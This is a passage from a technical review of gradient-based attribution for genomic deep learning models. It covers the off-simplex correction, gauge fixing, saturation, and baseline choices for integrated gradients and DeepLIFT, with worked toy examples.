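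Averaging, however, cancels whatever differs at random from one network to the next. If the off-simplex components of the 50 networks are independent, with a mean of zero, their average is typically only about 14% as large as a single one ($1/\sqrt{50}$). Let $\bar\mu$ be the mean gradient in the averaged map and $D$ the distance between the two maps along the simplex. The squared distance between the individual map and the average at a position is

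$$D^2 + 4(\mu - \bar\mu)^2.$$

The correction sets $\mu$ to zero. When $\bar\mu$ is close to zero, this removes nearly all of the second term, so the individual map has to move closer to the average. The result therefore supports the claim that off-simplex components vary between training runs. It doesn't independently show that the corrected map describes the biology or the individual network better.

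The remaining tests on real data were visual. They covered

- DeepSTARR, a model of enhancer activity (how strongly a piece of DNA boosts a gene), which the researchers retrained on 402,296 sequences;
- two versions of Basset, the accessibility model described earlier;
- four networks that predict accessibility profiles from ATAC-seq, a laboratory method for finding open DNA.

Tilted gradients appeared in all the networks, and corrected maps generally showed known motifs more cleanly. Among the ATAC-seq networks, the maps improved more noticeably for those that predict an average over 32-letter bins than for those that predict a value for every letter, whose maps were better before correction.

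These pictures show the correction at its best. Majdandzic and colleagues state in their methods that they chose sequences that had large angles and "demonstrated a compelling visualization of motifs" after the correction. They looked at many maps and write that they rarely saw one look worse, but they did not count the cases.

They also acknowledge that a correction can be subtle even where the angle is large. Many large angles occur at positions with low scores, where removing the off-simplex component makes little noticeable difference. The biggest changes came at positions where all four scores had the same sign.

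Considerable noise appears to remain after the correction. In 2022, Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks on the same synthetic task for *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, and kept the 327 that classified sequences very accurately. The quality of these networks' attribution maps varied widely and was not related to their accuracy. In one comparison, the researchers applied the gradient correction to two equally accurate networks. One network's scores formed tight clusters that matched known motifs, while the other's remained much harder to decipher.

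Sasse and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained one accessibility model four times from different initial weights and compared the networks' ISM scores. The scores from different networks had an average correlation of only 0.58, even though off-simplex behaviour cannot affect ISM. Off-simplex behaviour therefore cannot explain much of the disagreement between networks.

### Preventing the problem during training

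Since the off-simplex component depends on the initial weights and on weight decay, someone who trains with different settings should expect different angle counts.

Majdandzic and colleagues report that the correction can also serve as a penalty during training, which pushes the network's function to align with the simplex. A simple penalty of this kind would add the squared mean gradients to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}$:

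$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_l \mu_l^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. In principle such a penalty doesn't have to cost any accuracy, since a network with centred first-layer filters has every $\mu_l$ at zero and makes the same predictions, except near padded ends. But the penalty makes training slower, because each step has to differentiate a gradient. For a convolutional network, centring the filters once after training achieves the same thing far more cheaply.

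They suggest three existing training methods for future work, but two seem poorly suited to this problem. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of inputs. An average of two one-hot vectors still sums to 1, so the training data never leave the simplex. Manifold mixup averages the network's internal values instead, so the first layer still receives only real sequences. Both methods may make the network smoother along the simplex, but the loss still doesn't depend on how the network behaves off it. Randomized smoothing could help because it adds random noise to every entry of the input, which moves the input off the simplex.

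### Independent evidence

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the planted-motif test. The closest to an independent check is the 2024 study by Sasse and colleagues, who arrived at the same correction from ISM rather than from geometry. They call the 2023 evidence "empirical and anecdotal" but also a solid benchmark, and they refer readers to it instead of running their own.

Their comparison with ISM instead tests whether the scores match the network's own response to mutations. The advantage of gradient differences over the raw gradient across all four channels may be slightly inflated, because both the differences and ISM assign exactly zero to the letter already present.

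A second comparison avoids that problem by using one score per position. For ISM, this score is the average effect of mutating the letter. The same average computed from gradient differences is proportional to the corrected gradient × input score, so the test is whether corrected or uncorrected gradient × input matches ISM better. The corrected score again matched consistently better, though by a smaller margin. This result comes from real data and a network with a different architecture. It is good evidence for the correction, and it again suggests a modest gain.

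The match with ISM also varied with how Sasse and colleagues built and trained the network. The average correlation for gradient differences fell from 0.7 to 0.61 when they used ReLU throughout. It rose to 0.82 with AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, although that network predicted less accurately. The off-simplex component cancels in gradient differences, so it can't explain why they still differ from ISM. Sasse and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear effects, which a gradient at a single point cannot capture.

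Some researchers outside the original group now routinely remove the off-manifold component. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* (2026) subtracts the mean at each position from both ISM scores and gradients before searching for motifs. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* estimates the effects of mutations in RNA from gradient differences, which also cancel the component.

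No published study seems to have tested the correction by comparing results before and after it on a genomic model that uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Work on genomic language models, which learn to predict letters of DNA from the surrounding sequence, does not always apply the correction. *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (2025) includes a gradient-based measure of how strongly the prediction at one position depends on the letter at another. To compute it for SpeciesLM, a model trained on fungal DNA, the researchers replaced the token lookup with a one-hot array and a linear layer. This gave 16 derivatives for each pair of positions, one for every combination of input and predicted letter, and they took the largest absolute value. The method as described does not subtract the mean. For a given predicted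 letter, an off-simplex component adds the same number to the derivatives for all four input letters, so it could produce a high dependency score even where changing the input letter would barely affect the prediction.

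## What does the corrected score mean, and which average should be subtracted?

The geometric argument justifies subtracting the mean gradient but doesn't explain what the corrected score measures. Sasse and colleagues showed that this score approximates an average over mutations. The plain mean is one of many averages whose subtraction would remove the off-simplex component, and each gives the score a slightly different meaning.

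### An average over swaps

Let $t$ be the letter present at a position. According to the gradient, replacing it with letter $b$ changes the output by about $G_b - G_t$. Averaging over all four letters, including the "swap" of $t$ for itself, gives

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_b (G_b - G_t) = \mu - G_t.$$

The corrected gradient × input score is $G_t - \mu$, the negative of the average change in output from putting a random letter in this place. A positive score therefore means that the replacement would lower the output on average.

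In the earlier example, the gradient is (2.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.8) and the letter present is A. The estimated effects of the four swaps are 0, −0.4, −0.6 and −0.2. Their average is −0.3, and the corrected score is the negative of that, 0.3. The uncorrected score of 2.0 can't be interpreted this way, because any average of these effects lies between −0.6 and 0, so it can't be −2.0.

Researchers often summarise ISM in the same way. *Decoding exon inclusion in the human brain reveals more divergent splicing mechanisms* concerns a model that predicts how often cells keep a segment of a gene in the finished RNA. At each position, the researchers subtracted the mean of the four predictions from each letter's prediction. In *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic*, a letter's score is the negative of the average effect of its mutations, excluding the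 self-swap. Excluding the self-swap multiplies every score by 4/3 (0.4 instead of 0.3 in the example), so the ranking of positions stays the same.

A corrected score near zero does not show that a position is unimportant, because the score is a signed average and opposite effects can cancel. For example, if the gradient at an A is (1.0, 1.6, 0.4, 1.0), the corrected score is zero, even though the estimated effect is +0.6 for a mutation to C and −0.6 for a mutation to G.

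Majdandzic and colleagues warn that off-simplex noise makes it harder to trust gradient-based predictions of a mutation's effect. This is true if the prediction uses only the gradient in the new letter's channel, which is 1.4 for a mutation to G in the first example. Subtracting the original letter's gradient gives −0.6 and cancels the off-simplex component, so no correction is needed.

### Gauge freedom

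Physicists use the term gauge freedom for a change to a model's parameters or formula that doesn't affect any of its predictions. For sequence models, it means a change that doesn't alter the output on any real sequence. Fixing the gauge means adding a condition that picks out one of the equivalent versions.

*GaugeFixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025) gives a minimal example. A sequence has one position, which holds either A or B, and the model adds a constant to the letter's parameter. If the output should be 0 for A and 2 for B, the parameters (0, 0, 2) work, but so do $(z, -z, 2 - z)$ for any number $z$. Requiring the two letter parameters to sum to zero leaves only (1, −1, 1).

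A gradient defines a larger model of the same type. Near a given sequence, the network's output on another sequence $x'$ is approximately

$$f(x') \approx c + \sum_l \sum_a G_{l,a}\, x'_{l,a},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Adding $h$ to all four derivatives at one position and subtracting $h$ from $c$ changes none of these estimates. The off-simplex component is therefore a gauge freedom of the linear approximation, with one free number per position. Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, make this connection in general terms. They point out that many attribution methods amount to fitting an additive model around one sequence, so anyone who interprets the scores has to deal with its gauge freedoms.

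They describe several ways to fix the gauge, including the zero-sum gauge, in which the parameters at each position add up to zero. The constant is then the model's mean output over all possible sequences, and each parameter measures how far a letter moves the output from that mean. The gradient correction puts the linear approximation into this gauge.

The wild-type gauge sets the parameters for the letters of a chosen reference sequence to zero, so the other parameters are the effects of single mutations away from it. In the example, this means subtracting 2.0 instead of 1.7, which gives (0, −0.4, −0.6, −0.2). Predictions for genetic variants usually take this form. For instance, *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data* scores a variant as the prediction with the variant minus the prediction for the reference genome. The wild-type gauge suits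 that purpose, but it can't rank the letters of the reference sequence, because they all score zero.

Both are members of a larger family, in which one assigns probabilities $p_{l,b}$ to the letters at each position and requires

$$\sum_b p_{l,b}\, \theta_{l,b} = 0$$

for the parameters $\theta$. Each parameter is then the average effect of putting a letter at a position in sequences drawn from those probabilities. Equal probabilities give the zero-sum gauge, and putting all the probability on one sequence gives the wild-type gauge.

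Encoding DNA with three numbers per position instead of four, for example A as (1, 0, 0), C as (0, 1, 0), G as (0, 0, 1) and T as (−1, −1, −1), also avoids the problem. This leaves no spare direction, but the three numbers no longer correspond to the four letters. *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025) finds this trade-off in many models, and possibly in all but trivial ones, because their parameters can represent the effects of individual letters only if the model has gauge freedoms.

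The three-number encoding also involves a choice of average. Its all-zero vector is the average of the four letters' vectors, so gradient × input on a network that uses this encoding implicitly compares each letter with a uniform mixture. If the three derivatives are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, the four letters would get the scores $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$ and $-(g_1 + g_2 + g_3)$. These add up to zero, so the encoding has the zero-sum gauge built in.

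### Choosing the weights

For gradients, the whole family comes down to one formula. With $\pi_b$ as the probability of letter $b$ at the position, the score of the letter present is

$$s_\pi = G_t - \sum_b \pi_b\, G_b.$$

The corrected score is the negative of the expected first-order effect of replacing the letter with one drawn from $\pi$. Adding $h$ to all four derivatives adds $h$ to both the observed letter's derivative and the weighted average, because the probabilities sum to 1, so $h$ cancels. Every choice of $\pi$ therefore removes the influence of the off-simplex component from the score. Only the plain mean corresponds to the perpendicular projection onto the simplex, but that is not a biological reason to prefer it.

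The table applies the formula to the A in the example.

| Replacement drawn from | Probabilities (A, C, G, T) | Average subtracted | Score of the A | What the score compares the A with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters equally | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.70 | 0.30 | A random letter |
| An AT-rich genome | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 1.82 | 0.18 | A typical letter of that genome |
| A GC-rich genome | 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.42 | A typical letter of that genome |
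| The other letters equally | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.60 | 0.40 | The average mutation |
| Mutations that favour G | 0, 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | 1.50 | 0.50 | The mutation that is likely to occur |
| G only | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1.40 | 0.60 | One particular mutation |
| A only (wild-type gauge) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0 | Itself |

One could also weight the average by the letter frequencies at the same position in related species, which would compare the A with the letters that have persisted there through evolution.

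The choice of probabilities can change which positions look important. Suppose another position holds a G and has the gradient (1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.1). With equal probabilities, the G scores 0.15, half as much as the A. With the AT-rich probabilities, the G scores 0.21, more than the A's 0.18.

Part of this shift comes from $\pi$ itself, not from the network. A draw from $\pi$ returns the original letter with probability $\pi_t$, which leaves the sequence unchanged. The score is therefore $1 - \pi_t$ times the average harm from replacing the letter with a different one. In the AT-rich genome that factor is 0.6 for an A or T and 0.9 for a C or G, so rare letters get higher scores even when replacing them does no more harm. Equal probabilities give every letter the same factor and match the usual way of centring ISM scores, so they are a sensible default for attribution maps. Skewed probabilities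 make sense when the goal is to compare against a particular genome.

In a model with interactions, the choice of probabilities also affects how accurate the model is after its interaction terms are dropped, as an experiment by Posfai and colleagues shows. They fitted a model with terms for single letters and for pairs to measurements of how strongly variants of a protein called GB1 bind to an antibody. The measurements covered nearly all 160,000 variants that differ at four positions. They fixed the gauge in four ways, once with equal probabilities and once for each of three regions of sequence space where strongly binding variants cluster, and then dropped the pair terms. Each of the three regional models worked best on sequences from its own region, where it was far more accurate than the model based on equal probabilities.

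Reweighting a single gradient can't produce this benefit. The linear approximation has no pair terms to redistribute, so it makes the same predictions for every choice of $\pi$. The weighted score averages over the letters at one position while holding every other position fixed. Estimating a letter's average effect across a class of sequences requires computing gradients or mutation effects on many sequences from that class.

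### The slope along the simplex is not fixed either

All of these scores use $G_b - G_t$ to estimate the effect of a swap. But the earlier example with $x_A x_C$ showed that data don't determine the slope along the simplex at a corner either. The argument against the off-simplex component therefore seems to apply also to the component that the correction keeps.

Every entry of a one-hot vector is 0 or 1, so $x^2 = x$. *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs* (Zamuner and De Los Rios, 2021) uses this fact to rewrite a network's output as a polynomial in which no entry has a power above one. For the same reason, adding $x_A - x_A^2$ to any network leaves its predictions on one-hot inputs unchanged. But it changes the gradient with respect to $x_A$ by $1 - 2x_A$, which is −1 where the letter is A.

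In the example, this turns the gradient into (1.0, 1.6, 1.4, 1.8). The A's corrected score falls from 0.3 to −0.45. The A now looks like the worst of the four letters instead of the best, although no mutation's true effect has changed.

Zamuner and De Los Rios face the same difficulty. They offer two ways to compute the coefficient of an entry in their polynomial, the derivative at an all-zero input and the change in output when that entry goes from 0 to 1. For $x - x^2$, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

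One way to fill in the space between the corners without this problem is to use the multilinear extension, which is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed. *Efficient Informed Proposals for Discrete Distributions via Newton's Series Approximation* (Xiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. For DNA, the extension's value at a mixture is the average output over sequences in which each letter is drawn independently from the mixture at its position. Its derivative in channel $b$ at a position is the output with letter $b$ there, so differences between derivatives at that position are exactly the ISM scores.

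For the toy network that squares the number of matches to GATA, this extension gives a gradient of (16, 9, 9, 9) at position 2, in the order A, C, G, T. Subtracting the derivative for A from that for any other base gives −7, as in ISM, whereas the network's own gradient gives −8. The mean of the four derivatives is 10.75, which leaves a corrected score of 5.25 for A. Gradient × input needs this correction even without noise, because its uncorrected value of 16 is the output for the whole sequence.

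The drawback is that computing these derivatives takes as many runs of the model as ISM does. Ordinary training also doesn't push a network towards the multilinear extension.

Algorithms that sample from a distribution over discrete objects often use similar estimates. *Enhanced gradient-based MCMC in discrete spaces (2022)* describes an algorithm that treats a discrete function as continuous and uses a single gradient to estimate the effect of every possible one-step change. Such an algorithm can work despite some errors. Xiang and colleagues, for example, describe an optional step that evaluates the true function after each proposed change and rejects some proposals, so that the samples still converge to the right distribution. An attribution map has no such check unless someone also runs ISM.

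### How well do real gradients predict mutations?

The objection is mathematically correct. The reply is that trained networks rarely behave as badly as the data would allow. The most detailed evidence comes from Sasse and colleagues' accessibility network, which takes 251 letters of mouse DNA as input. The correlation between gradient differences and ISM averaged 0.7, and 87% of the profiles reached at least 0.6. Still, a correlation of 0.7 means that the gradient accounts for only about half of the variance in the ISM scores, and some motif-like patterns appeared in the gradient estimates but not in ISM.

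The estimates also carried over between training runs almost as well as ISM did, with an average correlation of 0.52 compared with 0.58.

The match between gradients and ISM seems more likely to come from the network's architecture than from the data. Early in training, when the network's predictions were no better than random, gradients matched ISM about as well as they did in the finished network. The output of a network made of smooth functions tends to change gradually between two corners, so the slope at one corner is related to the difference in output between them.

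The failures fit this explanation. Besides the drop with ReLU, agreement fell to 0.66 with max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each window. A letter that contributes to a value just below the largest has a derivative of zero through that value, although a mutation might make that value the largest. Agreement also tended to be lower in regions with low predicted accessibility.

More surprisingly, the gradient became less reliable as the network learned more. Its agreement with ISM peaked at 0.85 after seven passes through the training data and fell to 0.71 by the eleventh, when the network predicted best on held-out sequences. Networks trained on only 5% of the data had better agreement than those trained on all of it, but they missed some motifs. Sasse and colleagues suspect that networks learn simple additive effects first and interactions between letters later. If so,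 a large gap between the gradient estimate and ISM could help find sequences with strong interactions.

A test on RNA gave a less favourable result. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* compares two kinds of network that classify whether an RNA molecule encodes a protein. One is trained only to classify, while the other also learns to output the protein sequence. The second kind classified better, and its ISM scores were more consistent between training runs, with a median correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.53. But its gradients matched ISM poorly, while the match for the classification-only network was acceptable.

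Averaging gradients over a short path matched ISM better than using a single gradient, for both networks. The path started at the original sequence and went part of the way towards a sequence made up entirely of the new letter, so it never left the simplex. Going 25% of the way worked best for the network that output proteins, and 10% worked best for the simpler classifier. However, even the best gradient method on the protein network matched ISM less well than the worst one on the classifier.

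Averages over many molecules were more reliable than individual scores. When the researchers averaged the path-based estimates into profiles along the RNA, these correlated with the ISM profiles at 0.83 for coding RNAs and 0.97 for noncoding ones. They advise checking gradient-based estimates against ISM before relying on them, which seems right given how much the results vary between networks. A small sample of sequences can be used for this check.

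### Saturation

The largest error that the correction leaves behind is probably saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes to the input barely affect it. Suppose that the GATA network outputs a probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4m - 10)}},$$

where $m$ is the number of matching letters. On GATA, $m$ is 4 and $p$ is 0.998. The derivative for the A at position 2 is only 0.01, so the gradient estimate for a mutation to C is −0.01. In fact $p$ falls to 0.881, a change of −0.117, which is about twelve times as large.

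Subtracting an average cannot fix this, because the four derivatives are 0.01, 0, 0 and 0, so the score of the A is at most 0.01, whatever the probabilities. The gradient also underestimates the effect of mutations that would create a feature. On a sequence with one matching letter, gaining a second raises $p$ from 0.002 to 0.119, but the gradient predicts a change of only 0.01.

Differentiating the logit, $4m - 10$, instead of the probability easily fixes this case. The logit falls by exactly 4 with each lost match, as the gradient predicts. But units inside a network can saturate too. The RNA study already used logits, and its gradients still failed on the more accurate network.

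ISM avoids this error because it makes the whole swap. It still misses redundant features, such as two GATA motifs when either one is enough, and the gradient misses them too. Sasse and colleagues compare this to switching off a gene whose close relative takes over its function. DeepLIFT can assign importance to both motifs, but its scores depend on the reference sequence.

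## How do integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on DNA depend on the baseline?

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT deal with saturation by comparing the input with a baseline. In the saturated GATA network, the gradient at each letter is only 0.01. Integrated gradients with a baseline sequence that has no matching letters gives each letter 0.249, because the path from the baseline to the input crosses the steep part of the curve. However, the inputs along the path between the two sequences are not real sequences, and some baselines put them off the simplex.

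### The path at one position

Let $x$ be the one-hot vector at a position and $r$ the baseline's four entries there. IG follows the line $r + \alpha(x - r)$ as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Along this line the four entries sum to

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_a r_a + \alpha.$$

With an all-zero baseline, the four entries at each position sum to $\alpha$, the fraction of the path covered. The path is therefore off the simplex everywhere except at its last point. Halfway along it, for example, the vector for an A is (0.5, 0, 0, 0). If the baseline is a real sequence or the uniform mixture (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), its entries at each position already sum to 1, so the whole path stays on the simplex.

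Such a baseline also keeps the off-simplex component out of the score. Write $\bar G_a$ for the gradient averaged along the path and $\bar\mu$ for its mean over the four channels. The IG score of the position, summed over channels, is

$$\sum_a (x_a - r_a)\,\bar G_a = \sum_a (x_a - r_a)(\bar G_a - \bar\mu) + \bar\mu\Big(1 - \sum_a r_a\Big).$$

When the baseline's entries sum to 1, the last term is zero, and subtracting the mean from the averaged gradient does not change the score. With an all-zero baseline, the last term is $\bar\mu$, so the score includes the entire mean.

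The two earlier versions of the toy network that squares the number of matches to GATA show the difference. The modified one subtracts 8 times (the sum of the entries at position 2, minus 1), which changes no prediction on a real sequence. These are the IG scores of the A at position 2:

| Baseline | Original network | Modified network |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 4 | −4 |
| Uniform mixture | 3.75 | 3.75 |
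| TCGC (no matches) | 4 | 4 |

Checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem. The modified network outputs 16 on the sequence and 8 on the all-zero baseline, and the four scores of 4, −4, 4 and 4 add up to the difference of 8, as completeness requires.

The protection applies only to the sum over all four channels. In the modified network with the uniform baseline, the A channel contributes −2.25 and each of the other three contributes 2, for a total of 3.75. Keeping only the channel of the letter present, A, gives −2.25.

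### Averaged gradients without the difference

Some attribution maps show the averaged gradient $\bar G$ without multiplying it by $x - r$. These maps retain $\bar\mu$ even if the path never leaves the simplex. Majdandzic and colleagues describe their IG maps this way, as saliency maps averaged over 20 points on the path from an all-zero baseline. The gradient correction improved these maps and the expected-gradients maps from shuffled baselines. But position scores from the same shuffles would not have needed the correction if they were computed by multiplying the gradients by $x - r$ and summing over channels.

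If the path stays on the simplex, subtracting the mean from $\bar G$ removes the off-simplex component completely. On a path from all zeros, it removes only part of the problem. The points on that path lie off the simplex, where data don't constrain the slopes parallel to the simplex either. For example, adding

$$12\,x_{2,A}\Big(\sum_a x_{2,a} - 1\Big)$$

to the original toy network changes no prediction on a real sequence. But it changes the averaged gradient at position 2 from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (4, 6, 6, 6), and the corrected value for the A falls from 3 to −1.5. The correction did help in trained networks, so they presumably behave better than this, but a baseline on the simplex avoids the problem altogether.

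### DeepLIFT's hypothetical scores

DeepLIFT gives each channel a multiplier $m_a$, which plays the same role as the averaged gradient in IG. The contribution of a position is the sum of $(x_a - r_a)\,m_a$ over its four channels. To estimate what another letter $b$ would contribute in the same place, one can replace $x$ with the one-hot vector of $b$ and keep the multipliers:

$$h_b = \sum_a (\mathbf{1}[a = b] - r_a)\, m_a = m_b - \sum_a r_a m_a.$$

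The bracket $\mathbf{1}[a = b]$ is 1 for letter $b$ and 0 for the others. Genomics researchers call the four results hypothetical scores, because three of them belong to letters that the sequence doesn't have at that position. Those three are only estimates, since DeepLIFT would compute different multipliers for a different sequence. For the letter present, $h_b$ is exactly the position's DeepLIFT contribution.

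The formula subtracts one of the weighted averages described earlier, here taken over the multipliers with the baseline's entries as weights. With a uniform baseline, it subtracts the plain mean, which is the gradient correction applied to multipliers. If the baseline has a C at the position, it subtracts the multiplier for C. With an all-zero baseline, it subtracts nothing, so $h_b = m_b$ and any off-simplex component stays in the scores.

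tangermeme's *deep_lift_shap*, the manual page for a function in a Python library for sequence models, justifies the formula without any geometry. Putting one letter in a place means taking another one out, so the score has to count both changes. By default, the function makes 20 shuffled baselines, computes hypothetical scores against each, averages them and returns the scores of the letters present. The shuffles preserve how often each pair of neighbouring letters (dinucleotide) occurs, but break up motifs.

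A letter scores zero against any baseline that has the same letter in the same position. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* computes attributions for a sequence with two copies of the AP-1 motif. With a single shuffled sequence as the baseline, several positions inside one copy scored zero for this reason. The scores of the two copies became more similar as the number of shuffles rose from 1 to 50, with diminishing returns.

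### Do the corrected scores still add up?

DeepLIFT scores should add up to the change in prediction, $f(x) - f(r)$, so programmers can check their code by comparing the total with this change. The difference, called the convergence delta, should be zero apart from rounding errors.

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* works through a case where this check appears to fail. The model is a BPNet, a convolutional network that reads 2,114 letters, trained here to predict where the protein GATA2 binds. The input is a random sequence with the motif AGATAAG in the middle, and there are 20 shuffled baselines. tangermeme and Captum, a general attribution library, gave the same attribution scores. But tangermeme's convergence deltas were at most 0.0000002, while Captum's ranged from −2.3 to −3.8.

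tangermeme runs the check on the raw multipliers, while Captum runs it after converting them to hypothetical scores. Without the conversion, Captum's deltas were also close to zero. According to the tangermeme page, the scores no longer add up after the conversion.

That conclusion is too strong. Let $t_l$ be the letter present at position $l$. For a single baseline whose entries sum to 1 at each position, the corrected scores of the letters present add up to

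$$\sum_l h_{l,t_l} = \sum_l \Big(m_{l,t_l} - \sum_a r_{l,a} m_{l,a}\Big) = \sum_l \sum_a (x_{l,a} - r_{l,a})\, m_{l,a} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Captum's check instead sums all four hypothetical scores at every position, so its delta is the total for the letters not in the sequence. It doesn't indicate an error in the attributions.

In the GATA toy, DeepLIFT computes the multiplier for the squaring step by dividing the change in output by the change in the number of matches. With TCGC as the baseline, the matches rise from 0 to 4 and the output from 0 to 16, so each matching letter has a multiplier of 4. With GCGC as the baseline, the first letter already matches, so the matches rise from 1 to 4 and the output from 1 to 16, which gives a multiplier of 5.

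| | Baseline TCGC | Baseline GCGC | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of G at position 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Score of A at position 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Score of T at position 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Score of A at position 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Total for the letters present | 16 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Change in output from the baseline | 16 | 15 | 15.5 |
| Total for all four letters everywhere | 16 | 0 | 8 |

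With GCGC, the three letters missing from position 1 each have a hypothetical score of −5. Including them cancels the whole total of 15.

Averaging over baselines can also break the check if it happens before the scores are computed. The last column averages finished scores, which add up to the output minus the average output on the two baselines. Averaging the multipliers first gives 4.5 per matching letter. Multiplying that by the differences from each baseline predicts a change of 18 from TCGC instead of 16, and a change of 13.5 from GCGC instead of 15. The tangermeme example had the same problem, because Captum returns only averages over the baselines. Deltas computed by hand from its averaged multipliers were even larger than before, and they vanished when all 20 baselines were copies of one sequence.

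A correct check catches real mistakes. In the same example, tangermeme's deltas rose to between 0.66 and 1.40 for a different model output, the predicted binding profile, because the software had treated a custom nonlinear layer as linear. With a shorter motif, GATAA, the faulty scores highlighted the motif, but the corrected scores did not. The predicted profile showed no clear peak for this sequence either. Captum gave no warning, whereas tangermeme by default warns about any delta above 0.001.

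### Tests on simulated regulatory DNA

The all-zero baseline came to genomics by analogy with images. *Uncovering tissue-specific binding features from differential deep learning* compares it to a black picture. Unlike a black picture, which is a valid image, four zeros at a position don't represent any DNA letter.

Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, compared baselines on artificial sequences that resemble regulatory DNA more closely than sequences with randomly planted motifs do. They started with 400-letter regions from accessibility experiments in five human cell lines and used a motif-finding program to locate motifs. They then shuffled each sequence and put the motifs back in their original places. This preserves which motifs occur together and where they tend to occur. For each cell line, they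 fine-tuned two networks and used AUPR to measure how well the size of the attribution scores identified motif positions.

DeepLIFT consistently performed better with several shuffled baselines than with an all-zero baseline. The shuffled baselines also worked better than a baseline of expected letter frequencies, such as (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) for DNA in which 40% of the letters are G or C. Results improved with more shuffles, up to about 20. The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice between two versions of DeepLIFT's rules for nonlinear layers.

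Off-simplex behaviour may explain the weak results with zeros, but not those with letter frequencies, which lie on the simplex. A more likely reason is that DeepLIFT runs the network only on the sequence and the baseline, and letter frequencies are a mixture unlike anything in the training data, while a shuffled baseline is a possible DNA sequence. Part of the advantage of shuffled baselines may also come from averaging over several of them.

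IG does run the network on mixtures, and it did less well. In some tests it scored below even uncorrected gradient × input, although IG is meant to handle saturation. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the mixtures are the cause. When they followed the logit along the path from a baseline sequence to the original, it did not change smoothly and sometimes moved further from its final value. Too few steps do not explain the low scores, since 10 and 20 points on the path gave nearly identical results. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) had already replaced the straight path with nonlinear paths for models of RNA splicing.

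A path on the simplex is therefore not enough to make IG reliable. When the baseline is a real sequence, the total is the difference between two real predictions. But the way IG divides that total among positions depends on the network's behaviour on mixtures. In the GATA toy, one can add

$$24\, x_{1,G}\, x_{2,A}\, x_{2,C},$$

which, like the earlier $x_A x_C$ term, is zero on every real sequence. With TCGC as the baseline, this changes the four IG scores from 4, 4, 4 and 4 to 8, 0, 4 and 4. The total is still 16, and every step of the path is on the simplex. Subtracting the mean gradient makes no difference here.

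Prakash and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's "correct" positions are motifs that a program found, and some may have no effect in their context. *In silico* mutagenesis came second to DeepLIFT, perhaps because it correctly gave such motifs low scores, or because changing a single letter often isn't enough to disrupt a motif. The results are good evidence for shuffled baselines over zeros, but they don't establish that 20 shuffles are the best choice. *Tutorial A3* says that nobody really knows the best baseline, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate one.

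### What researchers use now

Shuffled baselines are common in recent work. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements* uses DeepLIFT with 20 shuffled baselines to interpret seq2PRINT, a model that predicts accessibility and the footprints that bound proteins leave on DNA. *A deep learning model captures position-specific effects of plant regulatory sequences* uses expected gradients with 10 shuffled baselines. Some of its inputs contain masked stretches of Ns, which the researchers copied unchanged into every baseline. These stretches score zero because the input and baseline are identical there.

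Others use real sequences as baselines. For a model of gene expression, *Base-pair resolution conservation data improves cell type specific sequence-to-expression prediction* averages DeepLIFT scores over 32 baseline sequences that contain no transcription start site, the place where a cell begins copying a gene into RNA. Expression should be low for these sequences, so the scores show what raises it.

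When a model has more than one kind of input, shuffling the DNA can cause a new off-manifold problem. The model in *Epigenetic conditioning improves sequence-based modeling of gene regulation across cell types* takes DNA and its methylation as input. Methylation is a chemical mark found mostly where a C comes before a G. Shuffling moved those CG pairs, so the methylation data no longer matched the sequence anywhere along the IG path. The methylation scores had spikes that the researchers considered likely to be spurious.

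Subtracting the mean at each DNA position cannot repair a mismatch between two inputs, so the researchers computed the DNA and methylation scores separately, which gave clean maps. For the DNA scores, they moved the existing methylation pattern to the new CG pairs and kept it roughly constant. For the methylation scores, they left the DNA unchanged and used a methylation level of 0.95 everywhere as the baseline.

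Attribution for some of the largest models uses no baseline. Borzoi predicts RNA levels along the genome from 524,288 letters of DNA, and its developers use gradient × input with the gradient correction for long sequences. For shorter stretches they use ISM and average the drop in output over all four letters. The corrected gradient estimates the same average, so the two maps are on the same scale. They also shuffle or randomise five to seven letters around a position, which can disrupt more of a motif than a single mutation does, and average the effect over up to 24 repeats.

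AlphaGenome's software includes a similar centring step for ISM. Google DeepMind's *alphagenome.interpretation.ism.ism_matrix* function subtracts the average score at each position from each letter's score. By default, it then shows only the value for the letter in the reference genome. Since ISM uses no gradient, the subtraction only expresses each letter's effect relative to the others.

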